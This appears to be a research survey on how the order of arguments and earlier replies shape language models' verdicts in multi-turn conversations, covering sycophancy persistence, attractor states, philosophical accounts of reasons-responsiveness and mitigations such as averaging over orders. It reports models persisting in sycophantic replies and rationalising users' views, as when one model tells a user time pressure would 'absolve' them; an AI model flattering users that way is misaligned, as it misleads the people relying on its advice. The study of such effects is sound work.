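Differences fade quickly in these chains, although Simhi and colleagues describe models as geometrically trapped by their history. Even at 0.40, the highest value in the table, only about 6% of a difference would remain after three turns. Differences actually last somewhat longer than this, because replies two and three turns back also had a small effect of their own.

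Some of the apparent influence of one answer on the next may come from the questions. Each question in these conversations resembled the one before it, so a difficult topic could produce a run of wrong answers without any such influence. When the researchers shuffled the topics, the carry-over of wrong answers fell to between 0.00 and 0.01, and the two sycophancy values fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

To control for difficulty, they tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions after different kinds of reply. A previous wrong answer made another one only about 3 percentage points more likely. A previous sycophantic reply made another one about 20 points more likely when the user was right but unsure, and about 13 points more likely when the user was wrong but confident. Sycophancy therefore seems to persist more than factual errors do.

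For the three open-weight models, Simhi and colleagues took the lists of numbers that represent the start of each reply inside the model, averaged them separately for replies with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. Larger angles tended to go with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78). That figure includes refusals, which had both the largest angles and the highest traces, so the relationship may be weaker for errors and sycophancy alone.

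When a model switched behaviour, its internal state usually turned through less than the full angle between the averages, as if it kept a trace of the earlier state. The study did not test whether altering the internal state would change the behaviour. Armstrong provides stronger evidence of a cause by removing the commitment direction, though that work concerns yes-or-no answers.

These conversations had a new question at every turn, so the results show how long a habit lasts. A position on a single question could last much longer because of the commitment effect.

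### Attractors in style and in stance

An *attractor* is a region that a changing system settles into from many starting points. A system with only one attractor ends up there wherever it began, but if there are several, the starting point may determine which one it reaches.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They first had each model debate a copy of itself and converted every reply into numbers that summarise its content and wording. The conversations began in a shared region and then separated, with each model ending in its own region. Repeated runs ended in similar places. Models also separated when the researchers told both copies to discuss the topic instead of taking sides.

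These regions largely reflect ways of talking. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, commented on the conversation itself far more than the others. The partner's influence was still present after twenty turns. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated its own copy. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way.

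Stances behaved differently from style. Ko and Geiping asked each model to rate its own stance after every turn. When models had no assigned sides, they settled at different levels, with Grok 4.1 more supportive of the statements and Claude Haiku 4.5 below the midpoint. In debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality from both sides. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

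Grok 4.1's replies could also become similar to its partner's in the numerical representation while their stances remained different. Convergence in style is therefore poor evidence that two conversations have reached the same moral position. An unchanged stance is also hard to interpret here, since the instruction to support or oppose the statement remained in the context.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found little change in values when models played people with given value profiles through a series of conversations. By the stricter of two criteria, values drifted from their initial position in 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's. The comparison understates late changes because it set the first two conversations against the complete history, which included those two. The profiles also gave the models something stable to return to, which a user asking an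 everyday question would not normally supply.

### The same answer with a different readiness to change

Even if two conversations end with the same verdict, their routes may still affect what happens next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Same Answer, Different Future* with a factual task about coin tosses. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both give heads a 50% chance, if they began with no idea of the coin's bias. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

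The researchers call the current prediction the *content* of a belief and its resistance to new evidence the *weight*. They measure weight by adding the same new tosses to different starting beliefs:

weight = number of new tosses × (effect of the old belief ÷ effect of the new tosses)

An ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more counts the old evidence four times as much as the new. The old evidence therefore has a weight of 16 × 4 = 64, the number of earlier tosses.

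Nine open-weight models received 64 coin tosses either as a complete sequence or as a count of heads and tails, which contain the same evidence about the coin. In six of the models, the researchers selected cases where the two forms had led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the sequence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the sequence moved 2.5 times as far as the other, and only in Qwen3-32B did the two move about equally. Across all nine models, the 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when given as a sequence and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The weights in the largest models were no closer to 64 than those in the smallest.

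Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that the models work out how much their evidence is worth each time they reread the text, rather than keeping a running count. They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by preventing later parts of the input from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses. The belief kept only 34% of its content and 29% of its weight, even though the network had already processed the remaining 16 tosses with access to the first 48. If this account is right, the route's effect persists mainly because the model can still read its text.

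It also shows that two conversations can both be at "buy" yet have different chances of switching after the next argument, a difference that a Markov chain based on verdicts leaves out. A moral version of the test could take two conversations that reached the same rating by different routes, add the same new argument to both, and compare how far each rating moves. The test would need enough repeated runs to separate a real difference from noise, but it wouldn't require knowing the correct weight for a moral argument. It could also reveal a lasting effect of speaking order in debates like Bandaru and colleagues', where models with similar closing attitudes might differ in how open they are to a further objection.

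Reasoning largely removed the difference between the summary and the full sequence in the coin task. When three of the open-weight models wrote out the counts before answering, 64 tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73% of the weight of the full sequence. Software that summarises a long conversation to save space could therefore preserve a model's answer but make it easier or harder for the next argument to change that answer. The direction of this effect varied among the open-weight models, so no single correction would work for all of them.

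## What order dependence shows about responsiveness to reasons

When a model reaches a different verdict because the same arguments came in a different order, something besides the arguments has influenced it, though it may still be responding to them. How much we can infer from this change depends on what responding to reasons involves.

The best-known account of responsiveness to reasons comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first published in 1998, argue that people control an action, in the sense that matters for responsibility, when it comes from their own *reasons-responsive mechanism*. The mechanism is the process that produces the action, such as deliberation or habit. Responsiveness requires both *receptivity*, the ability to recognise that certain facts are reasons, and *reactivity*, the ability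 to act on them. Someone who sees that they ought to return a lost wallet but keeps it is receptive without being reactive.

Responsibility doesn't require a mechanism that reacts to every sufficient reason, because people who give in to temptation are still to blame. But a mechanism that would react to just one possible reason is not enough. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that a shoplifter could meet that condition by being ready to refrain from stealing for a single odd reason. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns", and they therefore require regular receptivity to reasons, including some moral ones, but only weak reactivity. A model that advised against a purchase on learning that a factory exploited ten workers, but not on learning that it exploited a hundred, would have a strange pattern of receptivity.

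Language models can also recognise a reason (receptivity) without changing their answer in response (reactivity). In Sadhu and colleagues' logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini recognised nearly all the messages that weakened a conclusion but usually failed to withdraw the conclusion. Tennant and colleagues looked for phrases such as "this changes everything" in replies to everyday moral dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Pro used such phrases much more than the other models, but its ratings moved no further than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

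Applying this account to a model does not imply that the model is morally responsible. The account is useful because it defines responsiveness by what would happen if the reasons were different, which researchers can test by running more conversations. But responsiveness to reasons also requires a position to stay the same when the reasons do, and order tests check this requirement, which the account omits. A model could reverse a fifth of its verdicts when the same reasons are reordered and still be receptive and reactive enough to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's account.

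### From opposite verdicts to flawed reasoning

Tennant and colleagues argue that such reversals do expose flawed reasoning. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Two conversations contain the same dilemma and the same considerations for and against an action.
2. The order of the considerations has no bearing on what the person should do.
3. A reasoner whose verdict rests on the merits of the considerations reaches the same verdict whenever the considerations are the same.
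4. The model reaches opposite verdicts in the two conversations because of the order.
5. Therefore, the model's verdict does not rest on the merits alone, and its reasoning is flawed.

The comparison with a model that answers 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 3 = 5 is apt in one respect. A model can write a plausible justification for either verdict in a close dilemma, so a single conversation may look sound, and only comparing both orders reveals the problem.

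It is weaker in another respect, because mathematicians can prove that the order of addition never matters, whereas premise 2 needs a defence for each kind of dilemma.

Tennant and colleagues also emphasise that moral reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that new facts can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. Defeasibility is compatible with their argument, which concerns verdicts the model gives after it has received both sides.

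Noise affects premise 4, because some of the reversed verdicts would probably have changed in an identical rerun, and order does not explain those. But a verdict that changes when the conversation stays the same cannot rest on the merits alone either.

### Close calls

In an evenly balanced dilemma, a tiny bias can reverse the verdict. A model could therefore weigh reasons almost perfectly and still have a high flip rate on close dilemmas, the kind Tennant and colleagues chose.

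Answering this objection requires knowing the size of the bias, not just flip rates. Tennant and colleagues' regressions estimate both the effect of order and how much the dilemmas vary in how strongly a model favours acting. The table compares one standard deviation of that variation with the effect of reversing two arguments in separate messages, both in log-odds.

| Model | Difference between dilemmas | Effect of order | Effect of order as a share of the difference |
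|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.11 | 0.51 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.15 | 0.44 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.89 | 0.50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.08 | 0.39 | 19% |

These percentages are probably too high, because the data include conversations in which a further remark pushed against the model's advice, and this makes the dilemmas look more alike than they were. But the bias in the Gemini models still seems too large to matter only when the arguments are almost exactly balanced. The objection is stronger for Claude Opus 4.6.

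A close decision also doesn't justify a confident answer. Choosing arbitrarily between two equally good options isn't a flaw, but an adviser who sees that the options are close can say so, and Tennant and colleagues' scale has a midpoint for balanced advice. A model that firmly recommends buying in one order and firmly opposes it in the other misstates the strength of the reasons at least once, even if both choices are permissible. Premise 3 is therefore more defensible if it concerns how strongly the considerations support an action, rather than whether the verdict is for or against it.

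Researchers could test the objection by adding one modest reason to the same side in both orders. If the dilemma was nearly a tie and the bias was tiny, the model should then choose that side both times.

### What the order can tell a listener

Premise 2 is also open to challenge, because people usually choose the order in which they say things. Suppose a user says that the dollar store has everything the charity event needs, reads the model's advice, and then mentions the sweatshops. The second message may be a correction, or a sign that the sweatshops are the user's real concern. Tennant and colleagues set the order themselves, but the models had no access to that information. A model could therefore have had some reason to treat the later message as more important.

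Models sometimes draw conclusions from the sequence of a user's remarks. When the guest at the resort mentioned the armed guards, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the sequence as evidence about the guest's motives, replying that each round of the conversation "has escalated constraints to justify inaction". Tennant and colleagues suggest that Claude may have suspected a test.

Evidence about what a speaker wants is relevant to only some advice. Advice to a user choosing between two holidays should depend on what they care about. But the harm to workers in a sweatshop is no more serious because the buyer mentions it last. Claude's suspicion also made it resist the latest remark, so that kind of inference about the speaker would weaken the recency effect.

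This objection also fits poorly with the finding that Claude's verdicts changed with the order of the arguments but did not change detectably with the user's stated view. If the user's wishes were a good reason to change the advice, stating them clearly should matter more than hinting at them through the order of the arguments.

In a direct test, the user would explain at the start that they have shuffled the considerations and will send them in random order, so the order would not reflect their priorities. If the recency effect remained, the model would have no good reason to treat the later argument as a signal of those priorities.

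### When rational updating seems to depend on order

Premise 3 has a counterpart in the theory of knowledge, which Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, calls the Commutativity of Evidence Principle. It says that if what is reasonable for a person to believe depends on their total evidence, the order in which they acquired that evidence makes no difference.

Kelly illustrates the principle with two equally reliable authorities who disagree. A dogmatist who starts with no opinion believes the first authority they consult, then dismisses the second because they assume any evidence against their new belief must be misleading. Their final belief could then depend on whose office was nearer and so visited first, which seems a poor basis for a belief.

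A more modest way of updating can fail for the same reason. *The commutativity of evidence* considers people who move towards the opinion of each equally qualified person who disagrees with them. For example, someone who is 80% confident might move halfway towards a colleague at 40%, then halfway towards another at 20%, and end at 40%. If they met the colleagues in the opposite order, they would end at 45%.

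*Jeffrey conditioning* seems to be a more serious counterexample, because it is a respected rule for learning from uncertain evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised it for experiences such as glimpsing a piece of cloth in poor light, which may make it more likely that the cloth is green without making it certain. If E is the claim that the cloth is green and A is any other claim, the rule is:

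new P(A) = P(A | E) × new P(E) + P(A | not E) × new P(not E)

The experience changes the probability of E but not the probability of A given E or given not E. Suppose E starts at 50%, one look sets it to 70%, and a later look sets it to 40%. The observer ends at 40%, but would end at 70% if the order were reversed. The last look determines the result, which is an extreme form of recency.

Wagner reports in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that Rudolf Carnap explained to Jeffrey in the late 1950s what is wrong with this comparison. The 40% reflects both what the second look taught and what the observer believed before it. In 1978, Hartry Field separated the two by measuring how much each experience multiplies the odds. In the original order, the first look multiplies the odds by 7/3, taking the observer from 50% to 70%, and the second multiplies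 them by 2/7, taking the observer to 40%. In reverse order, the same multipliers take the observer from 50% to 22% and then to the same final belief of 40%.

Wagner shows more generally that the order has no effect if each experience has the same multipliers in both orders. Under mild conditions, this is the only case in which it has no effect. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues that anyone who thinks the order of such experiences should not matter therefore has reason to describe them by their effect on the odds.

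In *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, Lange (2000) defends the original rule without replacing its inputs. According to Cassell's summary in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2019), Lange argues that reversing the order of the probabilities does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them. A look that lowers someone's confidence from 70% to 40% must be more discouraging than one that lowers it from 50% to 40%. The two sequences therefore contain different experiences and, unsurprisingly, lead to different beliefs.

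This defence doesn't cover the moral dilemmas, where the user sent the same considerations in both orders. A model that gave each consideration a fixed force would reach the same position either way. If it took each message as indicating where its position should end up, it would show recency, much as in the naive reversal of Jeffrey's figures. The same words can have different force after different text, as a rebuttal does, but anyone who appeals to this has to explain what changed.

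### How early evidence changes later inquiry

Kelly has a better argument for some path dependence. He considers two people who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder. They read the same mixed set of studies, and each becomes more confident in their original view. In experiments where this happened, people examined the unwelcome studies more closely than the welcome ones and often found real weaknesses.

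Suppose someone who believes the death penalty deters murder and a sceptic both learn that a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour without it. The believer sees no need for another explanation, but the sceptic looks for one and may find it. According to Kelly, how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends partly on which alternative explanations a person knows. A sceptic who has found a plausible alternative can therefore reasonably give the fact less weight.

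Kelly distinguishes evidence in a narrow sense, such as the murder rates, from evidence in a broad sense, which includes the alternatives someone has thought of. Two people who learn the same facts in different orders may think of different alternatives, so they have the same narrow evidence but different broad evidence. They may then reasonably believe different things. This is consistent with the commutativity principle, because the order affects which broad evidence they have but not what that evidence supports.

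A discovery can justify a belief in this way, but the prior belief that prompted the discovery cannot. Kelly imagines Cebes, a companion of Socrates, hearing an argument that human souls are immortal. In one version, Cebes rejects the argument only because he already thinks its conclusion is false. In another, his disbelief makes him examine the argument unusually carefully, and he finds a subtle equivocation. His prior belief influences him in both versions, but he has a good reason to reject the argument only in the second.

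This distinction also helps decide whether a model's reasoning between turns counts as a new consideration. Suppose the user mentions the sweatshops first, and the model looks for alternatives and points out that a local school might lend the supplies. If it never thinks of this in the other conversation, the two no longer contain the same considerations, so premise 1 is false and a different verdict could be justified. But if the model writes only that buying would be wrong, it has added no new reason. If it later gives that sentence extra weight because it wrote it, that would be a commitment effect.

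The answer may also depend on what the software keeps between turns. If a model finds the alternative in its private reasoning, and the software deletes that reasoning but keeps the advice, the model must work out the reasons again before it can use them to defend the advice.

Kelly's argument does not readily explain the results for moral dilemmas. Closer scrutiny of opposing evidence protects early beliefs, so it should produce primacy, but the four models favoured the later argument. Such scrutiny could produce recency if a model found a real flaw in the first argument before reading the second. In the resort conversation, Claude called the holiday a weak reason in its first reply. That criticism would justify the final verdict only if Claude examined the later argument just as carefully.

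Kelly also argues that people who learn their habits of scrutiny favour their early beliefs should become less confident in those beliefs, which limits the defence further. He compares this to relying on a friend who passes on only bad news about a man called Leopold. A low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until one learns that the friend leaves out the good news. By the same reasoning, a known tendency to favour the later argument is a reason to be less confident in verdicts it may have influenced.

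### Philosophers and the trolley problem

People with years of training in moral reasoning also show order effects. Researchers usually demonstrate these effects with the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path.

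Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Their larger follow-up experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated how good or bad each action was on a seven-point scale. Overall, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. In another version, where a trapdoor dropped the victim onto the track, the figures were 46% and 70%.

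The order mostly affected judgments about Switch. Its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, where higher numbers mean morally worse. After judging that it was wrong to push or drop someone, people became more critical of diverting the boxcar.

Greater expertise did not reduce the order effect. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, but the size of the effect did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. Philosophers who said they already had stable views on the problem were no less affected. Instructions to reflect, with a compulsory 15-second delay, roughly doubled response times but did not detectably reduce the effect.

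If reversals expose flawed reasoning in models, they seem to expose it in ethics professors too. That doesn't make the test too strict, since experts can share a fault. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves treat the effect as a bias, though they leave open that it may have a rational explanation. But similar results cannot show that language models only imitate reasoning, because nobody would conclude from the professors' results that they cannot reason about ethics.

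The percentages are not a fair measure of whether people or models are more sensitive to order, because the two kinds of experiment differ. The philosophers judged two cases and rated the first before seeing the second, whereas Tennant and colleagues' models gave a final verdict on a single case after hearing both considerations. The philosophers' later ratings also moved towards their earlier ones, as a commitment effect would predict, while the models favoured the later consideration.

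A closer parallel is a question the philosophers answered after seeing all the cases, about whether they endorsed the *doctrine of double effect*. The doctrine holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect of achieving it, which could explain why pushing is worse than diverting the boxcar. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers in the first study who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

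The gap grew when the researchers also arranged a pair of cases about moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how much blame someone deserves. The doctrine was endorsed by 70% of people when both pairs came in the order that encouraged them to judge the cases differently, and by 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among ethics specialists with doctorates, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel suggests that the order influenced philosophers' judgments about the cases, and that some of them then chose principles to fit those judgments.

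The later experiment did not reproduce the order effect on the doctrine. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59% of the time when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second. That study used different accompanying cases and asked half the participants to reflect, so each result may be accurate for its own conditions. But the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their judgments about cases.

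Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order in which authors presented the cases and what they concluded. Years of work on a problem may remove an order effect that appears in a short questionnaire, though this informal check is weak evidence of that.

A model's well-argued justification is limited evidence that its reasons produced the verdict. Philosophers may argue well for a principle they chose to fit a judgment, and a model's justification can mislead in the same way. Tennant and colleagues had a judge model flag language that seemed to rationalise a user's view. In one flagged reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro explained why time pressure would "absolve you" of guilt about the sweatshop. Such language was more common when the user had stated a view, but it also appeared when the user had not stated one.

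### Stability without responsiveness

A model whose opinion is fixed before the conversation begins passes every order test, so stability under reordering is not enough to show that a model responds to reasons. Kelly's dogmatist, by contrast, starts without an opinion, adopts whichever view the first evidence supports, and then refuses to change it, so the final view depends on the order of the evidence.

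A useful assessment must therefore test whether a model's judgment changes when it receives a relevant reason, and whether it stays the same when the arguments are reordered. Tennant and colleagues included both tests. Their relevant remarks usually introduced a new practical constraint. In the dollar-store dilemma, for example, the user has ten minutes left and has just learned that the charity's main donor publicly boycotts the store.

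A relevant remark had roughly three to five times the effect of reversing the order of the arguments. The remarks moved GPT-5.4 Pro's ratings by 2.9 to 3.4 log-odds and Claude Opus 4.6's by 1.5 to 1.8, depending on the direction. Before the remarks, reversing the original arguments across two messages had moved GPT-5.4 Pro's ratings by about 0.7 to 1.1 and Claude's by about 0.4. The comparison is approximate because the estimates come from separate regressions.

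The remarks tested more than responsiveness to reasons, because another model wrote them to change the tested model's mind. The remark about the donor, for example, ends by asking whether buying the goods would destroy the charity. The irrelevant remarks, such as comments on the weather, applied no such pressure. The tested model may therefore have shifted partly because the user was insistent. A better control would be an equally insistent remark that gave an irrelevant reason, such as the colour of the store's sign.

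The table shows where the tested models fall, as far as the data allow. It includes one factual finding, from Igoe and colleagues, who detected no order effect in GPT-5.6 Sol's use of biological evidence, although they surrounded the important result with neutral filler.

| | Holds still when the arguments are reordered | Moves when the arguments are reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Moves for relevant reasons | Responsive to reasons: GPT-5.6 Sol on biological evidence (factual); all four models in the moral dilemmas, on average, when both arguments came in one message | Responsive but order-dependent: all four models in the moral dilemmas when the arguments came in separate messages |
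| Does not move for relevant reasons | Dogmatic: Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest, when given reasons to act in the dilemmas for AI agents | Arbitrary: none of the four models; Kelly's dogmatist belongs here |

The same model can appear in more than one cell because responsiveness depends on the situation. Fischer and Ravizza likewise assess the mechanism behind a particular action instead of the whole person. The placements are also based on averages, which don't show reversals on individual dilemmas.

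Claude still responded to reasons against acting, so it was not dogmatic in general. Tennant and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried a different kind of consideration, the action's effect on another person.

Claude's caution might be a response to reasons. Some of these dilemmas involve serious risks, and a careful adviser may need a stronger argument for a risky action than for holding back. Tennant and colleagues did not measure how strong the new reasons were, so we can't tell from their results whether Claude was too rigid.

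The table also shows why a flip rate is a poor target by itself. Training a model to ignore order could make it more responsive to reasons overall or make it dogmatic, and both changes would improve its score on an order test.

### Justified and unjustified path dependence

Kelly's distinction suggests a way to examine a single conversation in which the order of the arguments seems to have affected the model's advice. Suppose the model advises against buying when a user raises the sweatshops first and the need for cheap supplies second, but advises buying when the order is reversed. An experimenter can ask the model in the first conversation why it advised against buying.

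If the model answers only that it has already advised against buying, it is like Cebes when he rejects an argument because he disbelieves the conclusion. But if it cites the school's offer to lend the supplies, which came up while they discussed alternatives, it has a reason that would also count for someone who reached the question another way, and the path dependence may be justified.

The stated reason might still be a rationalisation, so the experimenter needs to check whether it affects the verdict. They can add the school's offer, as a plain fact, to a copy of the conversation that ended in favour of buying. If the model then advises against buying, the offer can explain why the two verdicts differed. If it still advises buying, some of the difference remains unexplained.

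In a second check, the experimenter copies the original conversation, keeps the offer as a fact in the user's message, and replaces the model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements. If the model no longer advises against buying, its advice depended on those earlier replies, and the experimenter should look in them for any new reason besides the offer. If the replies only repeated the verdict, the path dependence was unjustified.

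The offer also has to be real and relevant, and the model has to consider the other side with equal care. The model may have looked for alternatives only because the user mentioned the sweatshops first. Before the final verdict, the experimenter can ask it to look just as hard for reasons to buy, such as that the school might not have enough supplies or might deliver them too late. If the model still gives the same advice, this order of conversation has led it to a good reason that it missed in the other one.

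## Ways to make the final position depend less on order

### Averaging over several orders

Software can put the same arguments to a model in several orders, each in its own conversation, and average the results. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities of "buy" in m different orders, the *permutation average* is:

permutation average = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_m) / m

If the software runs every possible order, the average is the same whichever order the user chose.

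*Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2026) studies this average for yes-or-no questions about a set of evidence, such as whether some passages support a claim. When forecasts are scored with the −log q penalty, the average forecast's penalty is mathematically guaranteed to be no higher than the mean penalty of the forecasts from the separate orders.

For example, suppose a model gives "buy" a probability of 90% in one order and 30% in the other, so the average is 60%. If buying is right, the log loss is 0.15 bits in the first order and 1.74 in the second, a mean of 0.94, while the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.74. If buying is wrong, the mean loss is 1.92 and the averaged prediction's is 1.32. The guarantee holds in both cases, so using it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it only compares the averaged prediction with the mean loss across orders, not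 with the loss of the best order. If the model favors the wrong answer in every order, the averaged prediction will favor it too.

Averaging across orders can bring only a small gain. Chlon and colleagues gave two small open-weight models 3,059 factual items in up to 16 orders each. Averaging reduced the penalty (using natural logarithms) from 0.371 to 0.267 for Qwen2-7B, but only from 0.293 to 0.283 for Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the answer the model favoured in the original order, whether or not it was correct, so these figures don't show that averaging made the models more accurate. Giving some orders more weight improved the result by less than 0.0001.

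The main obstacle to running every order is the number of replies required. With four arguments in separate messages, a conversation takes five replies, including the final verdict, so running all 24 orders takes 120. Five arguments would take 720, so software has to use a sample of the orders. If the probability of "buy" varies across the 24 orders with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of six randomly chosen orders typically differs from the full average by about 7 points, and the average of twelve by about 4.

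Chlon and colleagues also propose a rule that uses the results from several orders to decide whether a system should answer or abstain. The rule was correct in 94.7% of cases with three orders, 96.2% with six and 97.1% with twelve. They suggest starting with three orders and running more only in borderline or high-stakes cases. This approach would also make sense for moral advice.

The rule doesn't carry over to moral dilemmas because it requires a reference answer, such as the result of a database lookup. The published formula also has a flaw. With a target reliability of 95%, the system would answer if every order gave the correct answer a probability of 10%, but abstain if every order gave it 99%. Some figures in the appendix don't follow this formula, so the experiment may have used a different one.

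### Choosing which orders to run

Some samples of orders cancel more of the bias than others. A common choice is rotation, which moves the first item to the end each time. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, compare it with a *Williams square*, a more balanced design from statistics. For four arguments, A to D, the two designs are:

| Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|
| A B C D | A B D C |
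| B C D A | B C A D |
| C D A B | C D B A |
| D A B C | D A C B |

With four arguments (A, B, C and D), rotation and the Williams square both put each argument in each position once. But rotation places A before B in three of the four orders and before D in only one. If A is more persuasive when it comes before B, rotation doesn't cancel that advantage. In the Williams square, every argument comes before every other argument in exactly two orders.

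Yuan and Yuan tested the designs on six-option factual multiple-choice questions, using six orders for each. The table shows, for the two newest models, how much of the variation between orders remained in the averaged prediction.

| Model | Random orders | Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.6% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

Averaging also made these models more accurate. Qwen3.8-27B answered 64.0% of questions correctly with a single order and 69.6% with the Williams square, and Gemma-4-31B improved from 69.8% to 76.5%. Averaging over random orders produced most of this gain, reaching 68.3% and 74.1%. The experiment reordered answer options, so the gains might differ for arguments.

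A developer who averages over rotations shouldn't use the same rotations to check for order effects. Yuan and Yuan prove that this check would miss exactly the effects that the averaging leaves in place. A better check uses orders that were not included in the average.

Rebuttals restrict the choice of orders further. If two of the four messages are rebuttals and each must follow the argument it answers, only six orders remain. A Williams square won't work in that case because it includes the reverse of each of its orders, so some rebuttals would come before the arguments they answer.

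### What an average can hide

Suppose one model gives "buy" a probability of 50% in every order, while another gives 90% in half the orders and 10% in the rest. Both average 50%, so the average hides the fact that only the second depends on order. A majority vote can hide even more. If a model recommends buying in 13 of 24 orders, the user sees only a recommendation to buy, not that the model advised against it in the other 11.

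Averaging can also make answers more stable without making them better. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a finding by Ok and colleagues that averaging each order with its reverse mainly reduces flips, partly because the model gives the same wrong answer more consistently. This can't be checked in a moral dilemma because there is no answer key.

Software should therefore report how much the answers differed between orders, as well as their average. It can't rely on the model's own confidence instead. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models on factual questions with text and images in six orders. The models' stated confidence understated the risk of a changed answer by 9 to 62 percentage points. Even the most stable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer in 13.4% of cases. Using three orders instead of six halved the computation and still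 revealed most of the changes.

When different orders lead to different answers to a moral dilemma, the software could report to the user that the case is close and give the main reason on each side. This is more informative than a confident verdict based on a narrow majority of the orders.

### Judging the arguments together in a fresh context

Tennant and colleagues found no significant average order effect when both moral arguments arrived in one message. This suggests a cheaper remedy, in which the software collects the arguments during the conversation and asks for the verdict in a new one:

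1. List the considerations and relevant facts from the conversation.
2. Leave out the model's earlier advice and any view the user has stated.
3. Put the list into a new conversation and ask for a verdict.

The list should also include facts that the model contributed. If it found out that a local school would lend the supplies for the charity event, the new conversation should include the offer but not the advice the model based on it.

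Summarizing the arguments combines well with averaging over orders because it takes fewer replies. With four arguments and the four orders of a Williams square, writing one summary and getting a verdict on it in each order takes five replies. Running the full conversation in each order takes 20.

The evidence for this procedure is indirect. Tennant and colleagues compared conversations that presented the arguments together or separately, but they did not move arguments from a finished conversation into a new one. Their study also doesn't show which format gives better verdicts. Shnaidman's neutral summary usually removed the effect of earlier pressure, but it was a fixed text, and most of the summaries that Lin and colleagues examined presented an open question as settled.

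Neutral summaries are hard to write, as the dilemmas prepared by Tennant and colleagues show. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to divide each dilemma into a neutral description, a reason for acting and a reason against, without adding anything. In the resort dilemma, Gemini listed the exploitation of local people as the reason for acting. Someone else might consider it a basic fact of the case and put it in the description, where the model would read it before either argument.

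A summary can also lose how certain a fact is, which argument answers which, and how much the user cares about each one. Losing the last of these matters when the right advice depends on the user's preferences.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a neutral summary. If the model from the original conversation writes it, its earlier advice may influence what it includes, which can bring back the order effect. A second model could work from the user's messages alone, but it would miss facts such as the school's offer. The user could correct the list before the model judges it, although they might favour their own side.

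A developer can test whether the summary preserves an order effect by running the conversation in both orders, summarising each version, and asking for several verdicts on each summary. Both summaries should list their items in the same order, so that only their content differs. If the verdicts on the two summaries differ by more than random variation would explain, the summaries have preserved some of the effect.

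### Training and examples

Developers can also try to make the model itself more consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open-weight model, to argue better about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

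For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers based on an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of answers in both orders and received a reward for the ones it judged better. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

The researchers then tested the model on 680 ambiguous dilemmas, presenting each one's two options in both orders, and on 1,391 requests for personal advice. They also gave the untrained model four worked examples in the prompt, chosen either at random or for the task.

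| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
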